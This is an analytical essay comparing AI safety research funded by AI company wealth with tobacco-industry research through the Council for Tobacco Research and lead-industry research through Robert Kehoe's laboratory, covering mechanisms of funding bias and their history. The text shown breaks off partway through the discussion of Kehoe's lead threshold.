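# AI safety research funded by AI fortunes, compared with tobacco- and lead-funded science

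## How a funder can bias research, and why the direction is disputed for AI

AI safety research is the study of whether advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers test AI models for dangerous abilities, look for training methods that keep a system acting as its makers intend (called alignment), and draft rules for companies and governments. Many of them worry most about catastrophe, meaning that AI causes mass death or humans permanently lose control.

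Much of the money for AI safety research comes from AI companies' own budgets and from the shares that founders, employees, investors and foundations hold in those companies. More money is coming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of the few companies building the most capable AI systems, has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

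Critics of this arrangement point to two older industries that paid for research on the dangers of their own products. In 1954 American cigarette makers set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research, which gave grants to university scientists. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) recounts that the companies privately accepted at the time that smoking caused cancer. Lead producers paid for the laboratory of the physician Robert Kehoe, who was for decades the leading authority on whether leaded petrol was safe. In both cases the research delayed recognition of the harm.

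Donors with AI wealth clearly have a conflict of interest, meaning a stake that could sway their judgement, whether or not it does. Funding bias is a stronger charge. It means that a body of research reaches systematically different conclusions from those it would reach if the funder had no stake.

### Four ways a funder can affect knowledge

The crudest way a funder can bias research is to change a study's result. This seldom takes fraud, because a study involves dozens of choices and some of them favour one answer. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Facebook. Researchers call a result statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce it, and they have some freedom over what counts as rarely. When Meta, which owns Facebook, measured benefits to its users' well-being, its researchers accepted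 results that chance would produce up to 10% of the time. When Meta and outside academics studied possible harms to the 2020 US election, they used a stricter test, which corrects for the number of comparisons in the study. Leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. Before the correction, chance would produce such a result 1.5% of the time. The corrected figure was 7.6%, so the team judged the effect not significant. It would have passed the 10% threshold used for benefits. The correction is good practice, but the problem is that it was applied to harms and not to benefits.

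A funder can also bias research by choosing who gets the money, even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose scientists disagree about how to test a heart drug, and one group's methods tend to make the drug look safe. If the manufacturer funds that group, its members publish more, win promotion and end up editing the journals. This happened with drugs for irregular heartbeat. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection, in which the funder picks researchers whose methods or views already suit it and then stays out of their work.

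Funders can also bias research by choosing which questions get studied. Coca-Cola has paid for a great deal of research on the link between obesity and inactivity. The link is real and the research may be sound, but a public that hears mostly about exercise hears less about sugar. Tobacco companies looked for other causes of lung cancer, such as asbestos and even, as Abdalla and Abdalla note, keeping birds as pets. Some critics see a version of this distraction research in AI safety itself. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticizes the idea that a superintelligent machine might subjugate humanity, and cites where grants go as evidence of the idea's influence, including OpenAI's own grants for research on controlling "superhuman" systems. Whether such grants distract anyone depends on whether the danger is real, which is disputed.

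Last, a funder can keep results unpublished. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice that asbestos damaged lungs, because their own workers fell ill, and they did not disclose it. Funding many studies and publishing only the convenient ones, usually called biased production, has the same effect. AI companies have unusual scope to withhold results. They do a large fraction of all AI safety research and have become much more secretive about their results since 2020, as Hiscott (2025) points out in *Smokescreen*.

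These practices leave different kinds of evidence. A careful reader can spot a slanted design in the published paper. Evidence of industrial selection has to come from grant records or comparisons across a whole field, because each paper may be faultless and the bias lies in which papers exist. Suppressed results come to light through leaks and lawsuits. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because litigation forced them to release their files in the 1990s. No court has forced AI donors to release theirs, and Abdalla and Abdalla, who studied technology companies' funding of universities, accordingly make no claim about intent. They argue that money can bias research without the funder intending it. Applicants learn what a funder likes and adjust their proposals, and a funder with a particular idea of the problem prefers people who share it.

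### What a finding is worth to the person who pays

A cigarette company stood to lose customers and lawsuits if scientists showed that smoking killed people, so any bias its money introduced would run toward doubt about the harm. The direction of bias is harder to predict when the funder holds AI shares. Research that leads a government to halt the training of larger models would probably reduce the value of those shares. Research that makes the models look powerful may raise it, since a machine that could threaten civilisation could presumably also do a lot of paid work. Research showing that a particular company handles the danger well helps that company with both customers and regulators.

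| Funder | "The danger is grave and calls for strict limits" | "The product is powerful and careful companies can manage the danger" | "The danger is small" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette maker (same findings about smoking) | Loses sales and lawsuits | Gains: filters can keep smokers buying | Gains |
| Frontier AI company | Loses if the limits bind; may gain if they burden rivals more | Gains customers, investors and a say in its own oversight | Gains lighter rules; loses the selling point of being careful |
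| Founder or employee with shares | Shares fall, though the finding may match a long-held belief | Shares rise and the job looks worthwhile | Shares may rise, but the belief looks mistaken |
| Investor with no safety commitments | Loses | Gains | Gains |
| Foundation that holds AI shares | Endowment shrinks; its grants look more necessary | Endowment grows; its grants look effective | Endowment may grow; the case for its grants weakens |
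| Donor with no AI shares | No financial effect | No financial effect | No financial effect |

The entries follow from what each funder owns and has publicly committed to, and they are not evidence of how anyone behaves. The middle column is the only one in which every holder of AI wealth benefits. If financial interest alone drove the findings, we would expect the literature to drift toward describing AI as "powerful but manageable".

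Financial interest is not the only possible explanation for these people's fear of AI, however. Many of them believed in the danger before they had the shares. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes joining the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) in 2019, on a team whose early hypotheses included "AI bad", and moving to Anthropic only in November 2025. Where the belief came first, a link between AI wealth and fear of AI is little evidence of what effect the wealth had. Worried people may simply have gone to work at AI companies that later became valuable. They could still have been influenced afterward, since a person can arrive with an honest worry and, over the years, come to hold a version of it that the employer finds acceptable.

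Holders of AI wealth also don't always act in their financial interest. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their own companies down, according to Pirate Wires' *meet effective altruisms new kingmakers* (2026), a commentary hostile to them. Many of the signatories stood to become rich when the companies went public. A slowdown that binds every company hurts each one less than slowing down alone, so the signatories may have been risking less than it seems, but cigarette companies' staff left no comparable petition. By contrast, *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists OpenAI's president and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the main backers of a political network opposed to much AI regulation.

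AI companies' public statements also differ from those of the tobacco companies. Shultz (2026) notes in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the filing for Anthropic's November 2026 public share offering warned that AI might end the world. Such warnings are weaker evidence of candour than they sound, because companies list every conceivable risk in these documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. Still, the warnings publicize a possible danger, whereas the cigarette makers' 1954 newspaper advertisement, which reached an estimated 43 million readers, was part of a campaign to sow doubt about the science.

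### The claim that the money buys alarm

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is the process by which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. On this view, frightening research helps a leading company because it brings on regulation that the company can afford to comply with and smaller rivals cannot.

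A year later, critics were making the same charge against the donors. Curi and Caputo (2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*) obtained a memo circulating in the White House, in which a political adviser to Donald Trump wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others, and many AI safety donors have ties to it. In a post on X, Bass (2026) argued that as a foundation's Anthropic shares rise in value, it can give more both to groups that publicise the danger of AI and to METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In Bass's account, the publicity creates demand for evaluators, and everyone involved needs Anthropic to prosper.

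Bass shows that several organisations share a source of money, but not that any of them changed a conclusion. One step in the argument suggests bias in the opposite direction, because an evaluator that needs Anthropic to succeed has a reason to go easy on its models. The argument also assumes that fear is good for business. It may sometimes be, but safety warnings by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, helped provoke political attacks on him, which Curi and Caputo describe as a worry for investors before the share sale.

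### The claim that the money buys reassurance

Other critics think the donors are too comfortable with the companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to lead the resistance to them. *ea as a moloch nobody chose*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the fullest version of the argument, which is based on industrial selection. In its account, Anthropic's employees become rich and give to AI safety, but they favour work compatible with Anthropic's continued operation, such as evaluations that feed into the company's own policies or alignment research that improves its products. Groups that want the company to stop, such as the campaign PauseAI, get little. This can happen without anyone ordering it and without all the donors agreeing, as long as enough of them lean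 the same way.

The essay considers the objection that a community may fund what it believes in, and answers that the problem begins when the recipient could no longer afford to publish a finding that threatened the funder, even if no such finding has come up. A drug company that pays for the institute evaluating its drugs has created this problem even if the drugs work and the scientists are honest.

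That is a claim about capacity, which is hard to observe, but the essay predicts that within five years money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of the funding of AI safety nonprofits, and that organisations recommending binding limits on frontier AI will grow more slowly than the field. The essay will have been wrong if instead more than half the money comes from outside the industry and funded research leads to binding constraints on Anthropic. Governments and older foundations have begun to pay for AI safety work, and the essay acknowledges that they could remove the problem.

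The two claims conflict less than their supporters think. Hiscott describes a cynical reading of AI leaders' warnings under which both would be true. On this reading, the leaders overstate the danger and how hard it is to manage, presenting themselves as the only people who can manage it, and regulators come to depend on them. A literature biased in this way would exaggerate the threat from AI in general and understate the need for anyone outside the companies to control it. One therefore has to ask separately whether researchers with AI funding rate the danger higher than others who have seen the same evidence, and whether they hold back from recommending limits that would cost their funders money.

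### What a conflict of interest does to a finding

None of this shows that a given finding is false. Meta has published research showing that features of Facebook help people through grief and encourage voting. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that each result may well be true, but they object that together the results give a partial picture. They say disclosing funding matters because it lets readers lower their trust by an appropriate amount.

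Accusers' ties to the AI industry are also a reason to check their accusations against AI safety groups, but they don't settle whether the accusations are correct. Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 posts from X for an advocacy piece, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, and found that much of the September 2026 campaign against these groups came from accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. Johnston grants that the safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism.

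A funder's bias can make a favorable finding weaker evidence and an unfavorable finding stronger evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product is as likely to be safe as dangerous. An independent laboratory reports "safe" for 90% of safe products and, mistakenly, for 20% of dangerous ones, so its report of safety makes safety 4.5 times as likely as danger. A laboratory funded by the manufacturer reports "safe" for 98% of safe products and 60% of dangerous ones, so its report of safety makes safety only about 1.6 times as likely. If the funded laboratory reports danger, danger is 20 times as likely as safety, compared with 8 times for the independent laboratory, because the funded laboratory rarely reports danger for a safe product.

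The calculation works only if the reader knows which way the laboratory is biased. Everyone knew this about the cigarette industry, so an industry scientist who found harm deserved close attention. In AI safety research, a reader who accepts the alarm claim will discount findings of danger, while one who accepts the reassurance claim will give them extra weight because they go against the laboratory's interest.

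## Tobacco: what the industry's files show about the research it funded

Outsiders first saw the tobacco companies' internal documents through leaks. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (Bero and colleagues, 1995) used documents from two connected cigarette makers, Brown and Williamson and British American Tobacco. These came from an anonymous source, Congress and a former executive. Lawsuits then brought out far more, including over 1.6 million pages from the Council for Tobacco Research.

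In 1999 the US government sued the main cigarette companies, the Council and the industry's publicity body, the Tobacco Institute, under a law written to fight organised crime. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury. The nine-month trial had 84 witnesses in person, 162 in writing and almost 14,000 exhibits, according to the appeal judgment, *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc.* (2009), by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In August 2006 Kessler ruled that the companies had deceived the public for more than fifty years. Her findings deserve more weight than a historian's reading of the industry's files, since the companies' lawyers could contest the evidence in court. The record still has gaps, because eleven senior people at Philip Morris broke an order to preserve documents. The court fined the company $2.75 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's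 *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

### From the Plaza Hotel to the Council

By late 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and smokers were worried. That December the presidents of the big cigarette companies met to plan a response. SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*, a page on a wiki hostile to the industry, places the meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The companies jointly hired a public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton. Its head, John W. Hill, convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, a 2024 review. Hill planned to publicize the views of scientists who doubted the link, partly by paying for research.

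The companies also agreed not to compete on safety. A planning memo from the firm recorded that nobody would advertise a filter, a longer cigarette or a special way of toasting tobacco as making a brand "less likely to cause you-know-what". This made commercial sense, because advertising a safer cigarette would have implied that ordinary ones were dangerous.

On 4 January 1954, the companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in hundreds of newspapers. It announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, founded by seven cigarette companies and seven other tobacco businesses, such as growers' cooperatives. For more than forty years, the companies maintained that nobody had proved that cigarettes caused lung cancer and that scientists needed to do more research.

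The evidence that the companies were lying is weaker for January 1954 than for later years. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, found that scientists had not reached a consensus before 1964, when the Surgeon General, the US government's leading public health official, reported that smoking causes disease. An honest sceptic could therefore have agreed with much of the Frank Statement. But Kessler also found that company staff acknowledged the link in internal documents during the 1950s while the companies denied it in public. The companies became more certain of the link over the following decades as their own scientists did more research.

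The committee appointed Clarence Cook Little, a famous cancer researcher and former president of the University of Michigan, as its scientific director. Little had bred some of the first genetically uniform laboratory mice and was among the first scientists to identify heredity as a possible factor in cancer. He served from the summer of 1954 until his death in December 1971. His appointment looks like an early case of industrial selection, since a geneticist with that background would naturally look for the causes of cancer in the patient as well as in the cigarette, without being told to.

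In January 1964, the month of the Surgeon General's report, the committee dropped the word "Industry" from its name and became the Council for Tobacco Research. Tobacco in Australia, a reference work on smoking, notes that the industry's research bodies generally had official-sounding names that did not indicate who paid for them.

### Grants chosen by scientists

The Council had no laboratory. University scientists sent it proposals, a board of outside scientists rated them, and the scientific director followed the board's advice very closely. This description comes from Harmon McAllister, the Council's last scientific director, who testified for the companies in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D.* (2005). He was by then a consultant to the dissolved Council and had been a witness in lawsuits about it since about 1993, so his account calls for some caution.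 The figures are more reliable, because most of them come from reports the Council published at the time.

By those figures, the Council spent about $317 million on research between 1954 and 1999, not adjusted for inflation and excluding the projects that lawyers chose. It made 1,335 grants to about 1,200 scientists at some 300 institutions. Research it funded led to at least 6,400 publications.

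Some of this research was very good. *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry* mentions that the Council helped pay for the immunology that won Baruj Benacerraf a Nobel prize. McAllister found that the journals that published the most papers listed in the Council's 1995 report were among the most cited in science. Tobacco money in general was respectable for a long time. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996) reports that 52 of the 95 medical schools that replied to a 1992 American Medical Association survey had received some.

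A study of the immune system may help explain how the body fights tumours, but it does not test whether cigarettes cause them. In the most direct tests that McAllister describes, a commercial laboratory, Microbiological Associates, exposed mice to cigarette smoke between about 1970 and 1981. These experiments cost nearly $12 million, just under 4% of the Council's research spending. The Council also paid another laboratory to expose hamsters to smoke, and before 1970 it funded similar work through ordinary grants. The rest of its spending cannot be cleanly divided by relevance to smoking, because almost any study of how cells become cancerous has some bearing on it.

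Even the mouse experiments only indirectly addressed what smokers wanted to know, which was whether smoking causes lung cancer. They were meant to find a breed that developed human-like lung cancer after inhaling smoke, so that scientists could study how the disease arose. Evidence from people had already settled the smokers' question by 1970, so cancer in mice would have told doctors little new about it, but the companies could have cited any mice that stayed healthy.

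The way the Council gave out money helps explain why it spent so little on testing cigarettes. About 95% went to grants, for which scientists proposed their own topics. At a meeting in 1968, Dr Endicott, an official of the US National Institutes of Health, told the Council's advisers and the cigarette makers that his agency received few proposals that were "right on target" in smoking and health. He thought the agency got specific answers most effectively by choosing the best-qualified person and negotiating a contract. McAllister cites the remark to defend the Council's contracts, but it counts against the Council's reliance on grants. A board that picked the best proposals it received would have funded little that tested cigarettes, even if every member voted honestly.

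The Council signed about 30 contracts, worth about $15 million. In 1977 Robert Heimann, the president of American Tobacco, complained to the Council's chairman that contract research "bastardizes a fine concept of objectivity". He said he worried that the advisory board was no longer free to make its own decisions. The chairman replied that the board approved every contract. Whatever his motive, the grants whose independence Heimann was defending rarely threatened his product, while the contracts might have.

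In 1978 the Council's directors, who represented the tobacco companies, authorised its lawyers to check that projects fell within what the Council could legally do. For several years afterward they reviewed some of the grant applications. McAllister understood that the lawyers also represented one or more of the cigarette companies.

### Projects chosen by lawyers

From 1966 the Council also paid for "special projects", which bypassed the advisory board. Outside law firms and the chief lawyers of six cigarette companies directed the process and commissioned the work for possible use in lawsuits. SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects* quotes Kessler's findings on this at length.

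| | Grants | Contracts | Special projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1954–1999 | About 1970 to the early 1980s | 1966–1990 |
| Who chose the work | Scientific director, advised by outside scientists | Scientific director, with the outside scientists' approval | Cigarette companies' lawyers |
| Money | Over $300 million | About $15 million | About $18 million |
| What it mostly bought | Biomedical research on topics that scientists proposed | Experiments exposing animals to smoke | Witnesses and evidence for courts, Congress and publicity |

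In January 1966, a lawyer named John Russell wrote to the president of the cigarette maker Lorillard that the industry's lawyers and the Council's staff were reviewing the research programme to draw up a master plan. He sorted research by its use to the companies. Some served "adversary needs", such as lawsuits and congressional hearings, some served "defensive needs", and the rest was basic research.

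One of the largest beneficiaries was Theodor Sterling, a statistician who had argued that studies of smokers paid too little attention to what people breathed in at work. Between July 1981 and March 1988, his company received about $2.5 million for six special projects, roughly a seventh of what the companies paid into the special projects fund in a quarter of a century. Sterling's argument had some basis, since workplace dust and fumes do cause lung disease, and US government health agencies also funded him. But a scientist who could tell a jury about other causes of disease was also very useful to lawyers defending cigarette companies.

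The lawyers also kept accounts, separate from the special projects, for paying expert witnesses and consultants. Recipients of money from one, Special Account No. 4, included the psychologist Hans Eysenck, who argued that personality helped explain why smokers got cancer, and Darrell Huff, the author of *How to Lie with Statistics*. A payment does not show that anyone changed a result, and the account also covered ordinary expenses. But the list of recipients, which gives no dates, also includes Sheldon Sommers, who chaired the Council's advisory board from 1970 to 1981 and then became the Council's scientific director. If the payments overlapped with those jobs, the lawyers were paying the person who led the supposedly independent review of grants.

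Much of the value of these projects depended on secrecy. The companies could read some papers before the scientists sent them to journals, and they had some say over what the scientists published. The Tobacco Institute then quoted recipients in press releases as though they were independent. At a meeting in January 1978, the lawyers advised those present to raise any questions about Special Account No. 4 by telephone, not in writing.

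Bero and colleagues concluded from the leaked papers that scientific merit played little role in the choice of outside research. McAllister, by contrast, described a board of scientists rating proposals. The accounts probably differ partly because Bero and colleagues were reading the lawyers' memoranda, which would deal most with the projects that lawyers chose. Their conclusion fits the special projects well, but it would be rash to extend it to all 1,335 grants, on which the Council spent more than sixteen times as much.

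### What the grantees believed

Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues (1991), in *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards of cigarette smoking*, surveyed the Council's grantees and found that the vast majority thought smoking was addictive and caused a wide range of serious and often fatal diseases. Of those surveyed, 93% strongly believed that smoking caused most deaths from lung cancer, according to Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes*. These findings suggest that the companies were not buying the scientists' opinions.

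The survey is weak evidence of what grantees believed in the 1950s, when sceptics were easier to find, because hardly any scientist still doubted the danger by 1991. Grantees also had a reason to distance themselves from the industry when answering a researcher from a cancer institute. Even so, agreement was so high that it is hard to believe the grants were turning many scientists into sceptics.

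The industry replied that it paid for studies without regard to their results. This may well have been true of most of the grants, and it posed little risk to the companies. No finding about how cells make proteins, for example, would have driven away customers.

Asking researchers whether their funder's product is dangerous is therefore an unreliable test for funding bias. Nearly all of the Council's grantees would have correctly said that cigarettes were dangerous. The bias lay in which questions they had money to study and in what the companies told the public about the research.

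### What the companies gained

The existence of the research mattered more to the companies than its findings, because as long as scientists were still investigating, the companies could say that nobody yet knew the answer. In a May 1972 memo to the Tobacco Institute's president, Fred Panzer, a publicist there, described the industry's approach as a holding strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", defending the public's right to smoke, and encouraging objective scientific research. Kessler quoted the memo in her opinion, in a passage that SourceWatch reproduces. Panzer listed research alongside the publicity because it served the same purpose.

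Warner (1991), in *Tobacco industry scientific advisors*, treats the research programme, and the independent board in particular, as part of the strategy of creating doubt. Honest reviewers served that strategy better than corrupt ones, because a board of obvious hacks would not have been credible. Respected scientists who chose good projects gave the Council a reputation that its owners could use, even if those scientists personally believed that cigarettes were deadly. Cummings and colleagues noted that the industry often pointed to the Council as evidence that it wanted to investigate the dangers of smoking. The Council also advertised its connection with Benacerraf's prize, although his work was on immunology.

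Some of the research also served as a distraction. *Tobacco in Australia* gives studies of air pollution and "sick" buildings as examples. As evidence grew that smoke harmed non-smokers too, the companies set up a separate Center for Indoor Air Research to handle the subject.

A subtler gain concerned what counts as proof. In *How the tobacco industry shaped (and continues to shape) the way scientists*, the tobacco researcher Stanton Glantz (2011) recommends "Inventing Conflicts of Interest", a paper by the historian Allan Brandt that, in Glantz's summary, shows how the industry's publicists influenced the way scientists, officials and journalists think about what it takes to prove something. The Council suited such an effort. If nobody may call smoking a cause of cancer until scientists have ruled out heredity, air pollution and everything else, each new study of heredity or air pollution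 is a reason to wait. The demand for such studies can be unreasonable even if many of them are sound.

Campaigners and historians broadly agree that the industry's deception delayed action against smoking. It is harder to say how much of the delay came from the grants and how much from advertising and lobbying, because the companies did all three at once. The Council may have contributed mainly by making the advertising believable.

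### How the Council ended, and what the court decided

Lawsuits by American states closed the Council. It stopped approving new grants in the spring of 1997, while the companies were negotiating with the states. In May 1998 the companies settled a case brought by Minnesota and agreed to dissolve the Council. It formally dissolved on 6 November 1998, and its closure was also required by the Master Settlement Agreement, a larger agreement with many states later that year. Scientists kept writing to ask for money for several years. Kessler's ruling later barred American tobacco companies from recreating the Council or similar bodies, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, a 2023 paper on the industry's presence at scientific conferences.

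At trial the companies argued that they had meant the promises in the Frank Statement and had kept them through four decades of grants. The number of grants and the quality of much of the science gave that argument some support. But the companies had promised to help find out whether smoking was dangerous, and they kept denying the danger in public long after they had accepted it in private. *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported Kessler's finding that they had "suppressed research" and destroyed documents. She found some of the government's allegations unproven, including the claim that the companies had deliberately chosen not to sell less dangerous cigarettes.

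The Court of Appeals upheld most of the ruling in 2009. It ordered Kessler to drop the Council from the case, but only because the Council had already dissolved and the law allowed orders only to prevent future fraud.

### A checklist for comparing other funders

Four features made the tobacco programme harmful, but not all of them applied equally to every part of it. Lawyers had full control only over the special projects, which took about one dollar in eighteen of the Council's research money. The much larger grant programme helped the companies mainly because they could cite it. A funder could therefore share one feature with the tobacco programme but not the others, so each is worth checking separately.

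- Is protecting sales the funder's only aim? The cigarette companies created the Council because news about cancer threatened their business. A donor who paid for AI safety research before owning any AI shares, or who keeps paying for work that could make those shares fall, is a poor match.
- Does the funder privately accept a danger that it denies in public? The evidence for this would be internal test results or messages in which an AI company's staff describe a model as much more dangerous than the company admits. A company that loudly warns about AI in general could still be hiding what it knows about its own product.
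- Do lawyers choose the research or control what comes out? Contracts that let a company's lawyers veto a paper would count, as would payments that the company hides from the public while presenting the recipients as independent. An ordinary check for security or trade secrets would count only if it also stopped embarrassing results.
- Does the funder use its grants as proof that the question is still open? An AI company would match if it told lawmakers to put off regulation until the research it was paying for had settled whether AI is dangerous.

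## Lead: how an industry-funded laboratory set the standard of proof

The makers of leaded petrol hired a doctor, Robert Kehoe, to study their product little more than a year after it went on sale, whereas smoking had been common for decades before the cigarette companies founded the Council for Tobacco Research. Several scientists had warned before the launch that leaded petrol might endanger the public, and its developers had admitted in 1922 that they had no experimental data on its safety. For about forty years after Kehoe was hired, industry paid for nearly all American research on lead poisoning, and most of the money went to him.

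Most people who have written about Kehoe are critics of the lead industry. A scientist working with the industry accused one of them, the researcher Herbert Needleman, of manipulating data. In *Lead*, Rosner and Markowitz (2001) used material they had gathered while preparing an affidavit for New York City's lawyers. But these writers quote letters and transcripts at length, and some of the most damaging statements are Kehoe's own.

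### The deaths of 1924

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that a small dose of tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking, the rattle of fuel igniting at the wrong moment. GM, Standard Oil of New Jersey and DuPont, which owned part of GM, sold the additive through a joint company, the Ethyl Corporation. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, shows from company memos that GM and Standard Oil knew of other ways to stop knock, including alcohol, although they told the government there were none. Lead was cheap, and Thomas Midgley, who led the research, expected it to earn about $36 million a year.

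Two workers died at GM's plant in Dayton, Ohio, in April 1924. The next month GM's research chief, Charles Kettering, hired Kehoe, a 30-year-old instructor at the University of Cincinnati, to investigate the hazards of making the additive (Nriagu, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, 1998). In the last week of October, 40 of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey fell severely ill, some with hallucinations, and five died (Rosner and Markowitz, *A 'Gift of God'?*, 1985). Counts of the deaths at the three companies' plants range from 13 to at least 19.

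GM had already arranged for the US Bureau of Mines to study the danger to the public. GM paid for the study, and the results carried the government's name. The first agreement, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. In June 1924 GM added a requirement that the Bureau submit manuscripts to the company "for comment and criticism". Two months later Ethyl asked for the right to approve them as well, and the Bureau agreed.

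The secrecy applied mainly to bad news. In July 1924 a GM research director told the American Medical Association that the unfinished study would show no danger from exhaust fumes. The Bureau released its reassuring findings the day after the fifth New Jersey worker died. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, objected that the Bureau had kept its animals in well-ventilated cages where lead dust could not build up.

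GM had also asked Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, to study the additive. He refused because he wanted more freedom than the company offered, and he became the additive's strongest critic. A company can end up with agreeable researchers simply because those who insist on independence turn it down.

### Who had to prove what

New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol after the deaths. In May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington. Most of the data presented there came from the industry or from studies it had paid for. Kehoe told the conference that the companies cared about facts. He said that if anyone showed leaded petrol was an actual danger to the public, its distribution would be "discontinued from that moment", but that something so useful should not be thrown away "on the basis of opinion". Nriagu calls this the "show me the data"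 rule.

The rule was partly a demand for good science, but it also left the public to bear the risk while the data were missing. Slow poisoning by exhaust fumes would take years to appear, so nobody could have had the evidence in 1925. Ethyl would keep selling until somebody proved the fumes harmful, and the public would breathe them in the meantime.

A New York hospital's medical director proposed the opposite rule, that leaded petrol stay off the market until someone had conclusively shown it was not poisonous. Defenders of lead later replied, correctly, that nobody can prove anything absolutely safe. But a government can require some evidence of safety and decide who should collect it.

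The conference partly did this. Ethyl suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of experts to run a publicly funded study. In about seven months, the committee examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers who had used leaded petrol for about two years and others who had not. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban. According to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, many of the members thought the study "half baked". The committee's estimate of how much lead reached the street relied on a test by Ethyl's laboratory, which suggested that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine.

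The committee warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for further research. The Public Health Service did not pursue that research. Kehoe wrote that the studies should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned", and he went on to conduct them with industry money. In 1928 he reported no evidence of a hazard. His rule might have done much less damage if the government had taken the committee's advice, because someone outside the industry would have been looking for the harm.

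### "The only source of new information"

The industry built and equipped the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati for Kehoe. It financed most of his research and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. He was the laboratory's director and a professor, and also Ethyl's medical director. In a letter to the university's president, he called the laboratory "the only source of new information" on safe levels of lead for workers and the public. His critics agreed, and Needleman (2000) writes in *The Removal of Lead from Gasoline* that most of the data on lead's toxicity came from the laboratory.

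Ethyl's contract with the Bureau of Mines shows how much control over publication the company was willing to demand. It had less need for such a clause with Kehoe, because he was its own medical director. Kehoe spoke openly about the industry's funding, telling a Senate committee in 1966 that the makers and distributors of lead additives had paid for most of the research on lead in the general population. This disclosure was of little use to senators because they had few independent studies to compare with his.

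Lead companies also funded the other well-known American researcher, Joseph Aub at Harvard. In 1921 the president of National Lead, the largest maker of lead pigment for paint, gave Harvard almost $14,000 as part of a joint industry contribution. After 1928 the Lead Industries Association, the producers' trade body, took over the funding. Rosner and Markowitz found that Aub studied adults who worked with lead and avoided the question of children. *Cater to the Children* (2000) argues that the industry, as a sponsor of research and a source of information, was well placed to protect children from lead paint but protected its sales instead.

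According to *Round and Round It Goes*, nine other countries and the Australian state of Queensland had banned or restricted lead paint by 1934, based on existing medical reports and without waiting for research from Cincinnati.

### Kehoe's case for a safe level

Kehoe's argument had four steps:

1. Lead occurs naturally in soil, food and water, so people have always absorbed some.
2. The body gets rid of lead as fast as it takes it in, once it has had time to adjust.
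3. Lead does no harm until it reaches a threshold, which Kehoe put at about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood.
4. The public is far below the threshold, so leaded petrol is no cause for concern.

Kehoe first needed people whom industry had not exposed to lead. He began with workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle the additive, found lead in their blood and called it normal. Critics pointed out that these men worked in a building where others were making a lead compound. Kehoe then went to a farming village outside Mexico City, where he tested the soil, food, water and tableware as well as the villagers' blood, urine and faeces. He found lead in the villagers too and concluded that it was a natural part of the body.

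But the villagers cooked and ate with pottery that contained lead. Kehoe had measured the lead in their dishes himself and dismissed it, according to Needleman's *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998). His chemicals, his instruments and the air of his laboratory also contained lead, which raised every reading. These errors made the natural level of lead look higher than it was, so the lead in ordinary Americans looked harmless.

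The second step rested on experiments in which volunteers ate or breathed measured amounts of lead for months or years. Kehoe found that the amount leaving the body usually came to match the amount entering it. This may well be right, but it is weak evidence of safety. In an invented example, a body gets rid of 1% of its stored lead each day. A person who absorbs 20 micrograms a day will accumulate lead until the body holds 2,000 micrograms, when 20 micrograms also leave each day. A person who absorbs 200 micrograms a day will reach balance with 20,000 micrograms in the body.

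Kehoe's threshold depended on what he counted as poisoning, which was illness that a doctor could detect in an examination, such as colic or convulsions. A child who had become slightly slower at learning would have passed that examination. Kovarik gives Kehoe's thresholds as 80 micrograms for adults and 60 for children, though Kehoe told the Senate in 1966 that poisoning had not appeared even in infants with levels below about 80.

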